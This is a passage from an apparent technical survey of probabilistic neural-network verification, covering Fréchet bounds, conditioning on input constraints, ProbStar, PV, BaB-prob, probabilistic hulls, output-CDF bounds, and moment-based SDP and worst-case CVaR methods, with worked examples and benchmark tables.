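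Fréchet's inequalities also apply to the outputs, since Hy ≤ w usually has several rows that must all hold. If a verifier shows that one row holds with probability at least 0.9 and another with probability at least 0.8, it can conclude only that both hold with probability at least 0.7. Using the smaller bound, 0.8, would be unsound.

### Two readings of a constraint

Adding a linear constraint to known marginals can have surprising effects. Let X₁ and X₂ each be uniform on [0, 1], and consider the probability that both are at most 0.5. As with the two uniform variables in the first section, this probability is 0.25 if X₁ and X₂ are independent, and can be anywhere in [0, 0.5] if their dependence is unknown, which matches the Fréchet bounds.

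Now suppose X₁ + X₂ ≤ 1. If both inputs are still uniform, their sum averages 1. A sum that never exceeds 1 can average 1 only if it equals 1 with probability 1, so X₂ must be 1 − X₁. Both inputs are then at most 0.5 only when both equal 0.5, which has probability 0.

An engineer might instead apply the same constraint by starting with two independent uniform inputs and discarding every pair whose sum exceeds 1. The remaining pairs fill a triangle with area 0.5. The square where both inputs are at most 0.5 has area 0.25 and lies inside the triangle, so the probability that a remaining pair falls in the square is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

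This procedure, called conditioning, changes the marginals because it keeps small values more often than large ones. Each input is now at most 0.5 with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5. The Fréchet bounds for the new marginals are [0.5, 0.75], so 0.5 is the lowest value they allow.

The two readings also respond differently as the constraint tightens:

| Constraint | Both inputs stay uniform | Independent uniforms, then conditioned |
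|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 0.5] | 0.25 |
| X₁ + X₂ ≤ 1.5 | [0, 0.5] | 0.286 |
| X₁ + X₂ ≤ 1.25 | [0, 0.25] | 0.348 |
| X₁ + X₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X₁ + X₂ ≤ 0.9 | No such inputs exist | 0.605 |

The middle column can be derived as follows. Each input is at most 0.5 half the time, so both are at most 0.5 as often as both exceed 0.5. If both exceed 0.5 and their sum is at most 1.25, X₁ must lie between 0.5 and 0.75, which happens a quarter of the time. The upper bound is therefore 0.25. The lower bound is 0 because X₂ = 1 − X₁ is always allowed. Limiting the sum to 1.5 doesn't change the answer, even though it removes an eighth of the square.

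Below 1, the constraint contradicts the marginals and S is empty. Any statement about all members of an empty set is true, so a verifier could correctly prove both that the network is safe and that it always fails. A tool that accepts constraints and distribution bounds should therefore check that at least one random input satisfies them all.

If the inputs are also assumed to be independent, even looser constraints lead to a contradiction. Independent inputs that can fall anywhere in their ranges reach every part of the box with positive probability, including any corner that a constraint cuts off. For the two uniform inputs, independence is therefore incompatible with any limit below 2 on their sum.

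Taken literally, the definition of S leaves the marginals unchanged, because the CDF bounds and the constraint apply to the same X. This interpretation is right if the bounds come from logged data. For example, logs from two thermometers in the same tank already reflect the fact that they never differ by more than 2 degrees. Conditioning on the constraint is appropriate if the engineer starts from a general assumption and then restricts it to certain cases, such as those where one train is ahead of the other, a constraint in a braking example by Goubault and colleagues. If both train positions had the same marginal, the first interpretation would be impossible, because the average gap would be zero while every gap had to be positive.

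Conditioning can also be written in the form of S. The engineer calculates the joint CDF of the pairs that remain after conditioning and uses it as both L and U, which makes the constraint redundant. This is straightforward for two uniform variables, but harder when the starting point is itself a set of distributions.

### What the algorithms use

Goubault and Putot present three algorithms for their two problems. None of them uses the constraint CX ≤ d, although it appears in the problem statement, and none takes the joint bounds L and U. Each algorithm starts with a separate list of weighted intervals for every input, which encloses that input's p-box.

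The three algorithms treat dependence between inputs differently. The interval algorithm also takes a record of which inputs are independent and uses calculations based on Fréchet's inequalities for the rest. The probabilistic zonotope algorithm builds one zonotope from the ranges of the inputs and attaches the distribution information to its noise symbols. The zonotopic Dempster-Shafer algorithm, the most precise of the three on independent inputs, builds a zonotope for every combination of intervals and multiplies the intervals' weights. Goubault and Putot state that this multiplication is valid only for independent inputs.

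They therefore solve a narrower problem than they define. Their guarantees cover inputs with separate p-boxes and, depending on the algorithm, independence or unknown dependence, but not a general set S. A user also can't simply add a constraint to the zonotopic Dempster-Shafer algorithm. If the constraint excludes any part of the box that independent inputs reach with positive probability, no input distribution satisfies all the assumptions.

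Ignoring the constraint is safe when the marginals stay fixed and the algorithm allows any dependence. The constraint then only removes members from S, so bounds computed without it remain valid. In the two-uniforms example, [0, 0.5] contains the correct answer of 0. This argument fails under conditioning. With X₁ + X₂ ≤ 0.9, the correct answer is 0.605, which is outside [0, 0.5]. If the algorithm assumes independence, its answer of 0.25 is wrong under both readings of X₁ + X₂ ≤ 1.

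Later work has not closed this gap. In January 2026 Goubault and colleagues repeated the problem statement, but their input model consists of imprecise marginals and a known copula, the function that describes how the inputs depend on each other. In June Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues allowed the copula to be imprecise too. They had not yet implemented their algorithm, which still does not handle the constraint CX ≤ d.

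Linear programming can use the constraint while keeping the marginals. Dividing each input's range into intervals turns the box into a grid of cells, and the probability of each cell is an unknown. The marginals fix the total for every row and column, and any cell entirely outside the constraint gets probability zero. A linear program then finds the smallest and largest probability of the event. Ferson and colleagues report that Berleant and Goodman-Strauss used linear programming for unknown dependence in 1998. Adding a linear constraint on the inputs would mostly mean setting some of the unknowns to zero.

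For the two uniform inputs with X₁ + X₂ ≤ 1.25, dividing each range in half gives four cells. The cell where both inputs exceed 0.5 contains some permitted points, so the program returns [0, 0.5]. Dividing each range into quarters rules out three of the 16 cells and gives [0, 0.25], the exact answer. The number of cells is the main difficulty, because five inputs with ten intervals each already produce 100,000 cells, and the verifier has to analyse the network on every cell that isn't ruled out.

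To condition on a constraint, a verifier can keep the original inputs and bound two probabilities. Let p be the probability that the input satisfies the constraint and the output is bad, and q the probability that the input satisfies the constraint and the output is good. The conditional probability of a bad output is then p/(p + q). If p lies in [p₁, p₂] and q in [q₁, q₂], this conditional probability lies between p₁/(p₁ + q₂) and p₂/(p₂ + q₁), provided neither denominator is zero. For example, if p is at most 0.01 and q is at least 0.4, the network fails on at most 2.44% of the permitted inputs. If the constraint describes a rare situation and the verifier cannot show that q is above zero, the upper bound is 1, which is useless.

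## Verifiers for one fully known distribution

If an engineer knows the exact distribution of the inputs, the set S from the previous section contains only that distribution, and the probability of a bad output is a single number. This number is still hard to compute, because the verifier has to divide the input space into regions, find those that lead to bad outputs, and calculate the probability of each. Polytopes fit the structure of a ReLU network but their probabilities are hard to calculate, while boxes have probabilities that are easy to calculate but fit the network poorly. Most of the methods below choose one shape and accept its drawback.

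### Exact sets with estimated probabilities

Hoang-Dung Tran and five co-authors introduced ProbStar in 2023. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a centre c, a matrix V of generator vectors, linear constraints Cα ≤ d, and a normal distribution for the free variables α. The first three define an ordinary star set, which contains the points c + Vα for which Cα ≤ d. The normal distribution gives this set a probability, P(Cα ≤ d).

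Suppose the inputs to the small network are the two independent Gaussians from before, with mean zero and standard deviations 2/3 and 1/3, truncated to the box. Then x₁ = 2α₁/3 and x₂ = α₂/3, where α₁ and α₂ are standard Gaussians truncated to [−3, 3].

The verifier then applies the exact star-set method, in which splitting a star set at a ReLU adds one linear constraint on α to each half. *NNV* uses star sets for exact analysis because affine maps and splits are easier to compute on them than on ordinary polyhedra.

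The first neuron of the small network is positive where 2α₁ > α₂, and the second where 2α₁ > −α₂. The boundaries of these regions divide the square of possible α into four pieces, with probabilities of about 35%, 15%, 35% and 15%. An output is bad if y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2. Where both neurons are positive, y₁ = −2α₂/3 and y₂ = 4α₁/3, so a bad output requires α₁ and α₂ to both be at least 1.5. Each condition holds with probability 6.56%, and both hold with probability 0.43%. This is the total probability of a bad output, because the other three pieces contribute none.

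Every set in this calculation is exact. The distribution of α never changes and the network only adds constraints on α, so the verifier doesn't have to transform the distribution. It only has to find the probability of the final polytope. In the example, that polytope is a square, so its probability is a product of two simple terms. In general, the polytope has slanted faces, and the Gaussian probability of such a region in several dimensions has no simple formula. Software has to integrate numerically, often by sampling, which gives an estimate whose error is also only estimated. ProbStar can therefore identify exactly which inputs fail while only approximating the probability of failure.

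The number of pieces can also double at every neuron. ProbStar limits this growth by dropping any branch whose probability is below a user-chosen threshold. The dropped branches could be entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so their total probability becomes a gap between the lower and upper bounds. The threshold limits the probability of each dropped branch but not their total. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, ran ProbStar on a rocket-landing controller with a threshold of 0.001, and in the worst case 83% of the probability remained undecided. They also note that ProbStar works only for ReLU networks, because it relies on listing the regions where the network is affine. Tran, Choi and colleagues, in *StarV*, later combined this kind of analysis with ordinary star-set verification in one tool.

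### Adding up proved boxes

A verifier can instead use approximate sets and keep the probabilities exact. It divides the input space into boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of each box is a product of terms computed directly from the individual CDFs. An ordinary sound verifier then tries to prove that every input in a box is bad, or that none is. The total probability of the boxes proved bad is a lower bound on the probability of a bad output, and one minus the total probability of the boxes proved safe is an upper bound. The gap between the bounds is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

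For the small network with uniform, independent inputs and the same bad outputs, cutting both input ranges at zero gives four boxes, each with probability 25%. Where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0, y₂ is at most 1. Where both inputs are at most zero, y₁ is never negative. Where x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, straight-line bounds on the ReLUs prove that y₁ is at least −2/3. With these bounds, the verifier proves three boxes safe, so the probability of a bad output is between 0 and 25%.

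Next, the verifier cuts the remaining box at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5. In the box where x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, neither neuron's input can be negative, so the network is affine there and the verifier can prove that every output is bad. The lower bound rises to 6.25%, which is the exact answer. The other three boxes each touch the bad box along an edge or at a corner, so no sound verifier can prove any of them safe. More cuts leave thinner undecided strips along the edges, so the upper bound falls towards 6.25% without reaching it.

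These proofs don't use the input distribution. With the Gaussian inputs from the ProbStar example, the boxes and the proofs stay the same, but the range after the second round of cuts is 0.43% to 25% instead of 6.25% to 25%.

### Branch and bound on the inputs

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) turns this approach into an algorithm called PV. PV starts with probability bounds of 0 and 1 and one box that covers the whole input space. In each round, it takes a batch of the undecided boxes with the most probability and uses CROWN to bound the network's output on all of them in parallel. When it can settle a box, it adds that box's probability to the safe or the bad total. If the new probability bounds are too loose to answer the user's question, it splits the undecided boxes and repeats. To choose which input to split a box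 along, PV tries each one with fast interval arithmetic and picks the split that brings one of the two halves closest to a decision.

The first box may be infinite, so Gaussian noise doesn't have to be truncated. PV splits a range that is unbounded on both sides at 0, and a range from a to infinity at 2a or 1, whichever is larger. For a standard Gaussian, splits at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 leave less than a quadrillionth of the probability above 8. That tail counts as undecided, but it hardly affects the bounds.

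PV can also answer questions that combine several probabilities. A network that approves loans satisfies demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, if it approves disadvantaged and advantaged applicants at similar rates. Boetius and colleagues require the ratio of the two rates to be at least some value, often 0.8. The ratio is

(p₁ / p₂) / (p₃ / p₄),

where p₁ is the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged and approved, p₂ the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged, and p₃ and p₄ are the same probabilities for advantaged applicants. Suppose each group makes up half of the applicants, p₁ is between 0.18 and 0.20, and p₃ is between 0.20 and 0.22. The ratio is then at least 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82, so PV can report that the network is fair without narrowing either range any further.

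PV needs a formula for the probability that the input lies in a box. Such a formula exists for independent inputs with known CDFs, mixtures of such distributions, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution out of conditional probabilities. Correlated Gaussians lack one, but an affine map can produce them from independent Gaussians, so PV adds that map in front of the network as an extra layer and works with the independent variables.

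PV can also condition on linear constraints. Boetius and colleagues do this by bounding two probabilities and dividing one by the other, much as in the previous section. PV can therefore use constraints that Goubault and Putot's algorithms do not use, but only when the user knows the distribution exactly.

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV's bounds are sound whenever the bounds on each box are. The proof does not cover rounding errors in the probabilities, although they say the method could be extended to handle them. They also prove that PV is complete under two conditions. First, the true value must not equal the limit being checked. In the uniform example, the true probability of a bad output is 6.25%, so PV can confirm that it is at most 10% once less than 3.75% of the probability is undecided, but would never finish checking whether it is at most 6.25%. Second, the output must have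 zero probability of lying exactly on the edge of the property. ReLU networks can break this condition because they can be constant over whole regions. For example, the small network outputs exactly (0, 0) for 37.5% of uniform inputs.

The completeness proof does not apply to the cutting rule used in the experiments, because that rule could run forever and never cut along one of the inputs. Cutting the longest side at regular intervals restores the guarantee, and Boetius and colleagues report that this version is about as fast.

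FairSquare is an older fairness verifier that uses a logic solver to find its boxes. Its comparison with PV used networks with two or three inputs and a single hidden layer of one or two neurons. On a desktop computer without a graphics processor, PV solved four problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44.

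These networks are tiny, so Boetius and colleagues also created a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. Each network uses one to eight inputs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the verifier has to check demographic parity between the sexes. Because every input is discrete, a computer could in principle check every combination, but four inputs have 38,000 combinations and eight have 2.4 billion. Enumeration was faster than PV for up to three inputs. PV solved each problem with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes but did not finish the eight-input problem within an hour.

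Network size mattered much less. With four inputs, PV's running time hardly changed between a network of ten neurons and one of 10,000. Boetius and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the larger networks were no more accurate and may not have had more complicated decision boundaries. The number of inputs is the more serious obstacle. Even for uniform inputs, the exact problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

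### Splitting on neuron signs

Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many for a verifier to split the range of each one even once. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on the sign of a chosen ReLU's input. That input is at least zero in one branch and negative in the other, so the ReLU is linear in both. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN, then bounds the network's output between two affine functions of the network's input. BaB-prob uses these functions to bound the probability that an input belongs to the branch and has the required output, and adds up the bounds over all branches.

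Suppose the inputs to the small network are uniform and we want the probability that y₁ > −1. If the verifier uses zero as the lower line for the first ReLU, the lower affine function before any split is −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 1.5. It exceeds −1 for 25% of inputs, and the upper function exceeds −1 for practically all of them, so the probability is between 25% and 100%. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ raises the lower bound to 75%, because y₁ cannot be negative in the half where x₁ + x₂ < 0. Splitting the other half on the sign of x₁ − x₂ makes the network affine in every branch and gives the exact answer, 89.1%. Splitting the inputs into boxes could only approach this figure, because part of the boundary of the region where y₁ > −1 is the diagonal line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

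In deeper layers, the verifier only bounds a neuron's input between two affine functions. For some network inputs, the lower function is negative and the upper one is positive, so the functions don't determine which branch those inputs belong to. Upper bounds on probability must count these inputs in both branches, while lower bounds must leave them out of both. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the neuron's uncertainty level. One version of BaB-prob keeps this level at zero by splitting neurons in layer order. Convolutional networks can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, so the other version ranks neurons by how much a split should tighten the output bounds and skips those whose uncertainty level is too high.

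Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The proof assumes exact branch probabilities, but each branch is a polytope, and as with ProbStar, a polytope's probability is hard to compute exactly. In their experiments, they estimated every branch probability from 100,000 random samples, so their results are statistical, whereas PV's bounds are guaranteed apart from rounding. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems they solved.

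That confidence comes from a formula for a single check with known branch probabilities. The program uses estimates of these probabilities and repeats the check until the result is conclusive, which gives it more than one chance to be wrong. Splitting also raises the estimate that the formula requires. To confirm a probability of at least 95% with 99.99% confidence, the estimate must be about 95.3% with one branch, but about 96.3% if the probability is spread over many small branches.

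The image experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Wang and Tsiotras added slight Gaussian noise to 30 correctly classified images per network. The verifier had two minutes to determine whether the correct label would score higher than one randomly chosen wrong label at least 95% of the time, which is easier than showing that it beats all nine others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved and includes two benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. PROVEN, an older method, computes affine bounds once and never splits.

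| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn (competition) | 4 | 20.0 | 100 | 95.0 | 81.7 |
| safenlp (competition) | 30 | 35.3 | 41.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 100 | 86.7 |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 56.7 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 784 | 23.3 | 0 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
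| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3.3 | 0 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

PV did best with four inputs and on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, but it fell far behind as the number of inputs grew. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PV because Wang and Tsiotras let it process only four boxes at a time on the image networks and eight on the competition benchmarks, although it is designed for large batches. PV also had to produce guaranteed bounds, while BaB-prob's were estimates. Larger batches would probably not have changed the outcome for images, though, since cutting each of the 784 inputs once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

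### Cuts that follow the boundary

PV cuts each range in the middle, regardless of where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies. Li and colleagues also use boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, but they try to place the cuts near that boundary. Their method takes Gaussian inputs. If the inputs are correlated, it tilts the boxes to line up with the distribution, so that each box's probability is still a simple product.

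In each round, the algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs random points from it through the network. Half of the points follow the input distribution and half are uniform, so that the edges of the box get some points too. If the sample contains both safe and bad points, the algorithm discards most of those whose outputs are far from the boundary and draws more. It then fits a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the sample at some value of one input so that the outputs on each side are as similar as possible. A penalty discourages splits that make very thin boxes. Each leaf of the tree is a new box, which CROWN tries to prove safe or bad.

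Suppose the trees for the small network with uniform inputs cut at x₁ = 0.97 and x₂ = 0.48, and later at x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = 0.51. Once CROWN has proved which outputs are good and which are bad outside the narrow strips between these cuts, which may take further cuts, the probability of a bad output is between 6.06% and 6.70%.

The random points affect only where the algorithm cuts. An unlucky sample can produce useless boxes, but it can't make the bounds wrong, because a box counts as safe or bad only after CROWN has proved it. This is the main difference from PT-LiRPA, described earlier, which uses sampled values inside the proof. The algorithm starts from a bounded region containing more than 99.999% of the probability. Starting there doesn't affect soundness either, because everything outside the region counts as undecided.

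Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually reduces the total undecided probability below any limit the user sets. Their experiments used a looser rule, stopping when no single undecided box had a probability above the limit. The result is still sound, but as with ProbStar's threshold, many low-probability boxes can add up to a wide gap.

They tested the method on aircraft and rocket control. They also compared it with a simpler branch and bound that halves the longest side of each box, which they attribute to Boetius and colleagues. On tanh versions of nine ACAS Xu networks, the regression trees left less probability undecided every time. But Boetius and colleagues recommend a different cutting rule because it works better than halving the longest side, so the comparison does not show that regression trees outperform PV at its best.

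The method also works on tanh networks, whereas ProbStar and the exact branches of BaB-prob apply only to ReLU networks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also found that a box that barely touches the boundary can need many cuts.

### Bounding the whole output distribution

All of these methods take the property as given, so a new limit on the output requires a new calculation. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the entire CDF of the output, so an engineer can read off bounds on the probability for any limit.

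The CDF can be computed exactly for some ReLU networks if the input density is a piecewise polynomial on a box, as it is for uniform inputs. The network divides the box into polytopes on which it is affine. For each threshold t, the algorithm takes the part of every polytope where the output is at most t, divides it into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions), and integrates the density over each simplex with an exact formula. With uniform inputs to the small network, the parts where y₂ ≤ 1 have a total area of 4.75 out of 8, so the CDF of y₂ at 1 is 59.4%. This result is a counterexample to the remark in Tran's slides on ProbStar that no verification method can compute a network's safety probability precisely, although it applies only to small networks and densities of this type.

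For a Gaussian or another smooth density, Kofnov and colleagues divide the box into small simplices and enclose the density between two constants on each one. If the density varies between 0.30 and 0.34 on a simplex, the lower bound uses 0.30 everywhere on it and the upper bound uses 0.34.

For other activations, such as tanh, the algorithm also has to build two ReLU networks, one never above the original network on the input box and one never below it. It finds the range of values that can enter each neuron and divides it into segments on which the activation curves in only one direction. Where the curve bends upwards, line segments that join points on the curve lie above it and tangents lie below it. Where it bends downwards, the reverse holds. These lines form piecewise linear upper and lower bounds on the activation, which can be written as sums of ReLUs. The algorithm then combines the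 bounds layer by layer. For an upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the previous neuron's upper bound and each negative weight by the lower bound.

The network that is never below the original exceeds any threshold at least as often, so its CDF is a lower bound on the original's CDF, and the other network's CDF is an upper bound. The two curves look like a p-box, but the gap between them comes only from the approximation, because the input distribution is known. More segments and smaller simplices narrow the gap.

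Kofnov and colleagues prove that for any continuous function of the inputs, there are bounds of this kind that converge to the true CDF wherever it has no jump. If the CDF has no jumps at all, the bounds converge uniformly, so one level of refinement achieves a chosen accuracy for every threshold. The inputs must have a continuous density on a bounded box, so Gaussian noise has to be truncated and the probability beyond the cut-off accounted for separately.

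The small network fails this last condition, since y₂ equals 0 for 37.5% of uniform inputs. Kofnov and colleagues' exact method can handle this network directly. But if a lower approximation gave −0.01 instead of 0 on those inputs, its CDF would be at least 37.5% at −0.01, where the true CDF is 0. Refining the approximation moves this error closer to y₂ = 0 but does not reduce its height.

The theorem also doesn't specify how much computation a given accuracy requires. The number of polytopes can grow in proportion to the network's width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers. For three layers of 12 neurons, that is 12⁶ (about 3 million) with two inputs and 12⁹ (about 5 billion) with three inputs.

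The experiments therefore used small networks with one to three random inputs. One was a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, trained on medical data from people with diabetes. For each of 73 test cases, Kofnov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen input. The upper and lower CDFs were 0.013 apart on average. Two further experiments, on iris flowers and wines, replaced missing measurements with random values, and the average distance ranged from 0.00008 to 0.076.

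They also compared the bounds with simulations of 100 million samples. In the diabetes experiment, the simulated CDF fell outside the guaranteed bounds at 7 of 20 points on average. Where the CDF is nearly flat, the bounds are so close together that even a tiny sampling error puts the simulated value outside them, so this doesn't mean that the simulation was badly wrong.

### When the distribution is wrong

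For one known distribution, the width of a verifier's range reflects only how far the calculation has progressed, not any doubt about the distribution. In the ProbStar example, the probability of a bad output is 0.43%, and a verifier with enough time could narrow its range to between 0.42% and 0.44%. But if the Gaussian for x₂ is really centred on 0.5 instead of 0, the correct probability is the 3.0% found earlier, and running the verifier for longer would only narrow the range further around 0.43%.

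Wrongly assuming independence has the same effect. If x₂ always equals x₁/2, the probability of a bad output rises from 0.43% to 6.6%, even though each input's individual distribution is unchanged.

In practice, the distribution is often an estimate. Boetius and colleagues obtained the input distribution for MiniACSIncome by fitting a Bayesian network to census data. When PV proves that a classifier meets the fairness limit, the proof applies to people drawn from that fitted model, so the classifier could still miss the limit in the actual population. Kofnov and colleagues obtained distributions for the missing flower and wine measurements from a statistical procedure that fills gaps with plausible values, so their guaranteed bounds also depend on that procedure.

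An engineer could repeat the calculation for several plausible centres of x₂, but the separate results would not be a proof for the centres in between or for distributions with a different shape.

A verifier's proofs for the boxes it has already settled hold for any distribution, so they are still useful here. After the first round of cuts in the earlier example, only the box where both inputs are at least zero was undecided. That box has a probability of 25% if the Gaussian for x₂ is centred on 0 and about 50% if it is centred on 1. The probability rises steadily in between, so 50% is a sound upper bound for every centre from 0 to 1. This bound is very loose, but it covers the whole set of distributions without any new analysis of the network. Computing it requires the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the undecided box. PV, BaB-prob and the other verifiers in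 this section do not calculate this maximum, because each takes a single distribution as input.

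## Verifiers for inputs with known moments or a nearby distribution

An engineer who does not trust any single input distribution can describe a family of them without bounding a CDF. One option is to fix the mean and covariance of the inputs and include every distribution that matches them. Another is to start from an approximate distribution, such as the empirical distribution of logged inputs, and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it.

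### What a mean and a variance can prove

Suppose X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a network fails when X is at least 3. If X is Gaussian, the probability of failure is 0.00135. If the shape is unknown, the best bound comes from a short argument. For any a ≥ 0, X ≥ 3 implies (X + a)² ≥ (3 + a)². The average of (X + a)² is 1 + a², so

P(X ≥ 3) ≤ (1 + a²) / (3 + a)².

The right side is smallest at a = 1/3, where it equals 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. No better bound exists, because a variable that equals 3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 with probability 0.9 has the right mean and variance. Using only the mean and variance gives a bound 74 times the Gaussian probability. Cantelli's inequality gives the general bound, 1/(1 + t²), for a threshold t standard deviations above the mean. At t = 5 the bound is 3.8%, while the Gaussian probability is about three in ten million.

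The small network shows the same effect. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and standard deviations 2/3 and 1/3, and an output is bad if y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2. If the inputs are independent Gaussians, the probability of a bad output is about 0.45%. Every bad output requires x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2, which is 2.12 standard deviations above the mean of that sum, so by Cantelli's inequality the probability is at most 1/(1 + 4.5) = 18.2% for any distribution with these moments. A distribution on three points reaches this bound, with 18.2% of its probability at (1, 0.5), so no verifier that uses only these moments can prove a tighter bound.

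### Quadratic constraints and confidence ellipsoids

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, first replace the distribution with a region that contains the input with probability at least p. For n inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, they use the ellipsoid

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n / (1 − p).

The left side has mean n, so it exceeds n/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, whatever the distribution's shape. A smaller limit is enough for Gaussian inputs. With two inputs and p = 0.95, it is 5.99 instead of 40, which makes the ellipsoid about 2.6 times narrower in every direction. If the network maps the whole ellipsoid into the safe set, the output is safe with probability at least p. Checking that the network does this is ordinary verification with an ellipsoid instead of a box.

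To carry the ellipsoid through the network, Fazlyab and colleagues describe each ReLU by inequalities of degree at most two. The equation h = max(0, z) holds exactly when h ≥ z, h ≥ 0 and h² = zh. Another inequality links pairs of neurons:

(h_j − h_i)² ≤ (h_j − h_i)(z_j − z_i).

It expresses the fact that two ReLU outputs never differ by more than their inputs do, or in the opposite direction.

A proof is a weighted sum of such constraints. For example, suppose z lies in [−1, 1] and we want to prove that h ≤ 1. The following identity is enough:

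1 − h² = (1 − z²) + (z − h)² + 2(zh − h²).

The first term is non-negative because of the input range, the second is a square, and the third is zero because of the ReLU. Therefore h² ≤ 1.

For a whole network, a computer has to find the weights. The leftover expression, here (z − h)², can be written with a symmetric matrix, and it is never negative if the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Optimization under this kind of condition is called semidefinite programming, and solvers handle it efficiently at moderate sizes. Fazlyab and colleagues also treat the output ellipsoid as a variable and minimize its volume. The result can be loose, because one set of weights has to work for every input. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron's input is never negative, h ≥ z becomes an equality, so the weight on it may take either sign and there is a wider range of weights to choose from.

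They tested the method on random networks with two Gaussian inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. They plotted the 95% output ellipsoid together with 10,000 sampled outputs and the exact image of the input ellipsoid, but gave no running times or volumes.

The ellipsoid itself can cost more than the treatment of the ReLUs. In the small network, the input (1, 0.5) gives a bad output, and the left side of the ellipsoid inequality equals 4.5 there. The ellipsoid has to stay smaller than that, which limits p even if the verifier handles the network perfectly:

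| What is known about the inputs | Highest possible probability of a bad output | Best bound from a confidence ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussians | 0.45% | 10.5% |
| Mean and covariance | 18.2% | 44.4% |

An ellipsoid counts large deviations in every direction as failures, although only deviations towards large x₁ and x₂ are dangerous here.

### The average of the worst cases

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, keeps the quadratic constraints but measures risk differently. Let L be a loss that is positive when the output is bad. The conditional value-at-risk at level ε, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. It can be computed as

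CVaR_ε(L) = min over β of { β + E[max(0, L − β)] / ε }.

The worst-case CVaR is the largest value this takes over all distributions with the given mean and covariance.

If the worst-case CVaR is at most 0, then the chance constraint P(L > 0) ≤ ε holds for every distribution in the family. For any one of these distributions, let β attain the minimum. The expectation is non-negative, so β cannot be positive. If β = 0, the expectation must be zero, so P(L > 0) = 0. If β < 0, the quantity inside the expectation exceeds −β whenever L > 0, so the expectation is at least −β P(L > 0). Then β − β P(L > 0)/ε ≤ 0, and dividing by −β gives P(L > 0) ≤ ε.

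Under a single distribution, a loss can meet the limit on failure probability and still fail the CVaR test. A loss that is −1 in 95% of cases and 3 in the other 5% meets a 10% limit, but its worst 10% averages 1. CVaR is stricter because it also limits how bad the failures are. When both tests must hold for every distribution in the family, they can give the same result. If X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its worst 10% averages at most 3, so the loss X − 3 passes the CVaR test at ε = 0.1, the same level that Cantelli's inequality gives.

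When the loss is quadratic, a semidefinite program computes the worst-case CVaR of the input loss exactly. Only this step uses information about the distribution. A second matrix condition then proves that the output loss is no larger than the input loss for every input, so the output's worst-case CVaR is no larger either.

For ellipsoids centred on the mean, Kishida proves that this approach gives the same input regions as the earlier one, with ε = 1 − p. It improves on the earlier one for other shapes, such as half-spaces and polytopes. In the small network, the input loss x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 passes once ε reaches 18.2%, compared with 44.4% for the ellipsoid. To use this loss, the verifier would still need a matrix condition that connects it to the output.

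Kishida's first experiment used a simple control loop whose controller had two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The two methods gave identical output ellipsoids, as the proof implies. Some samples from a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution fell outside them, which the guarantee allows as long as it happens rarely enough.

The second experiment used a classifier for 8×8 images of handwritten digits, with 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Kishida drew inputs from six distributions with the mean and covariance of the images of a 6, and set ε to 0.2. The margin is the score for 6 minus the highest other score:

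| Input distribution | Classified as 6 (%) | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100 | 4.28 |
| Power law | 97.3 | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 98.6 | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 98.5 | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 94.3 | −0.09 |

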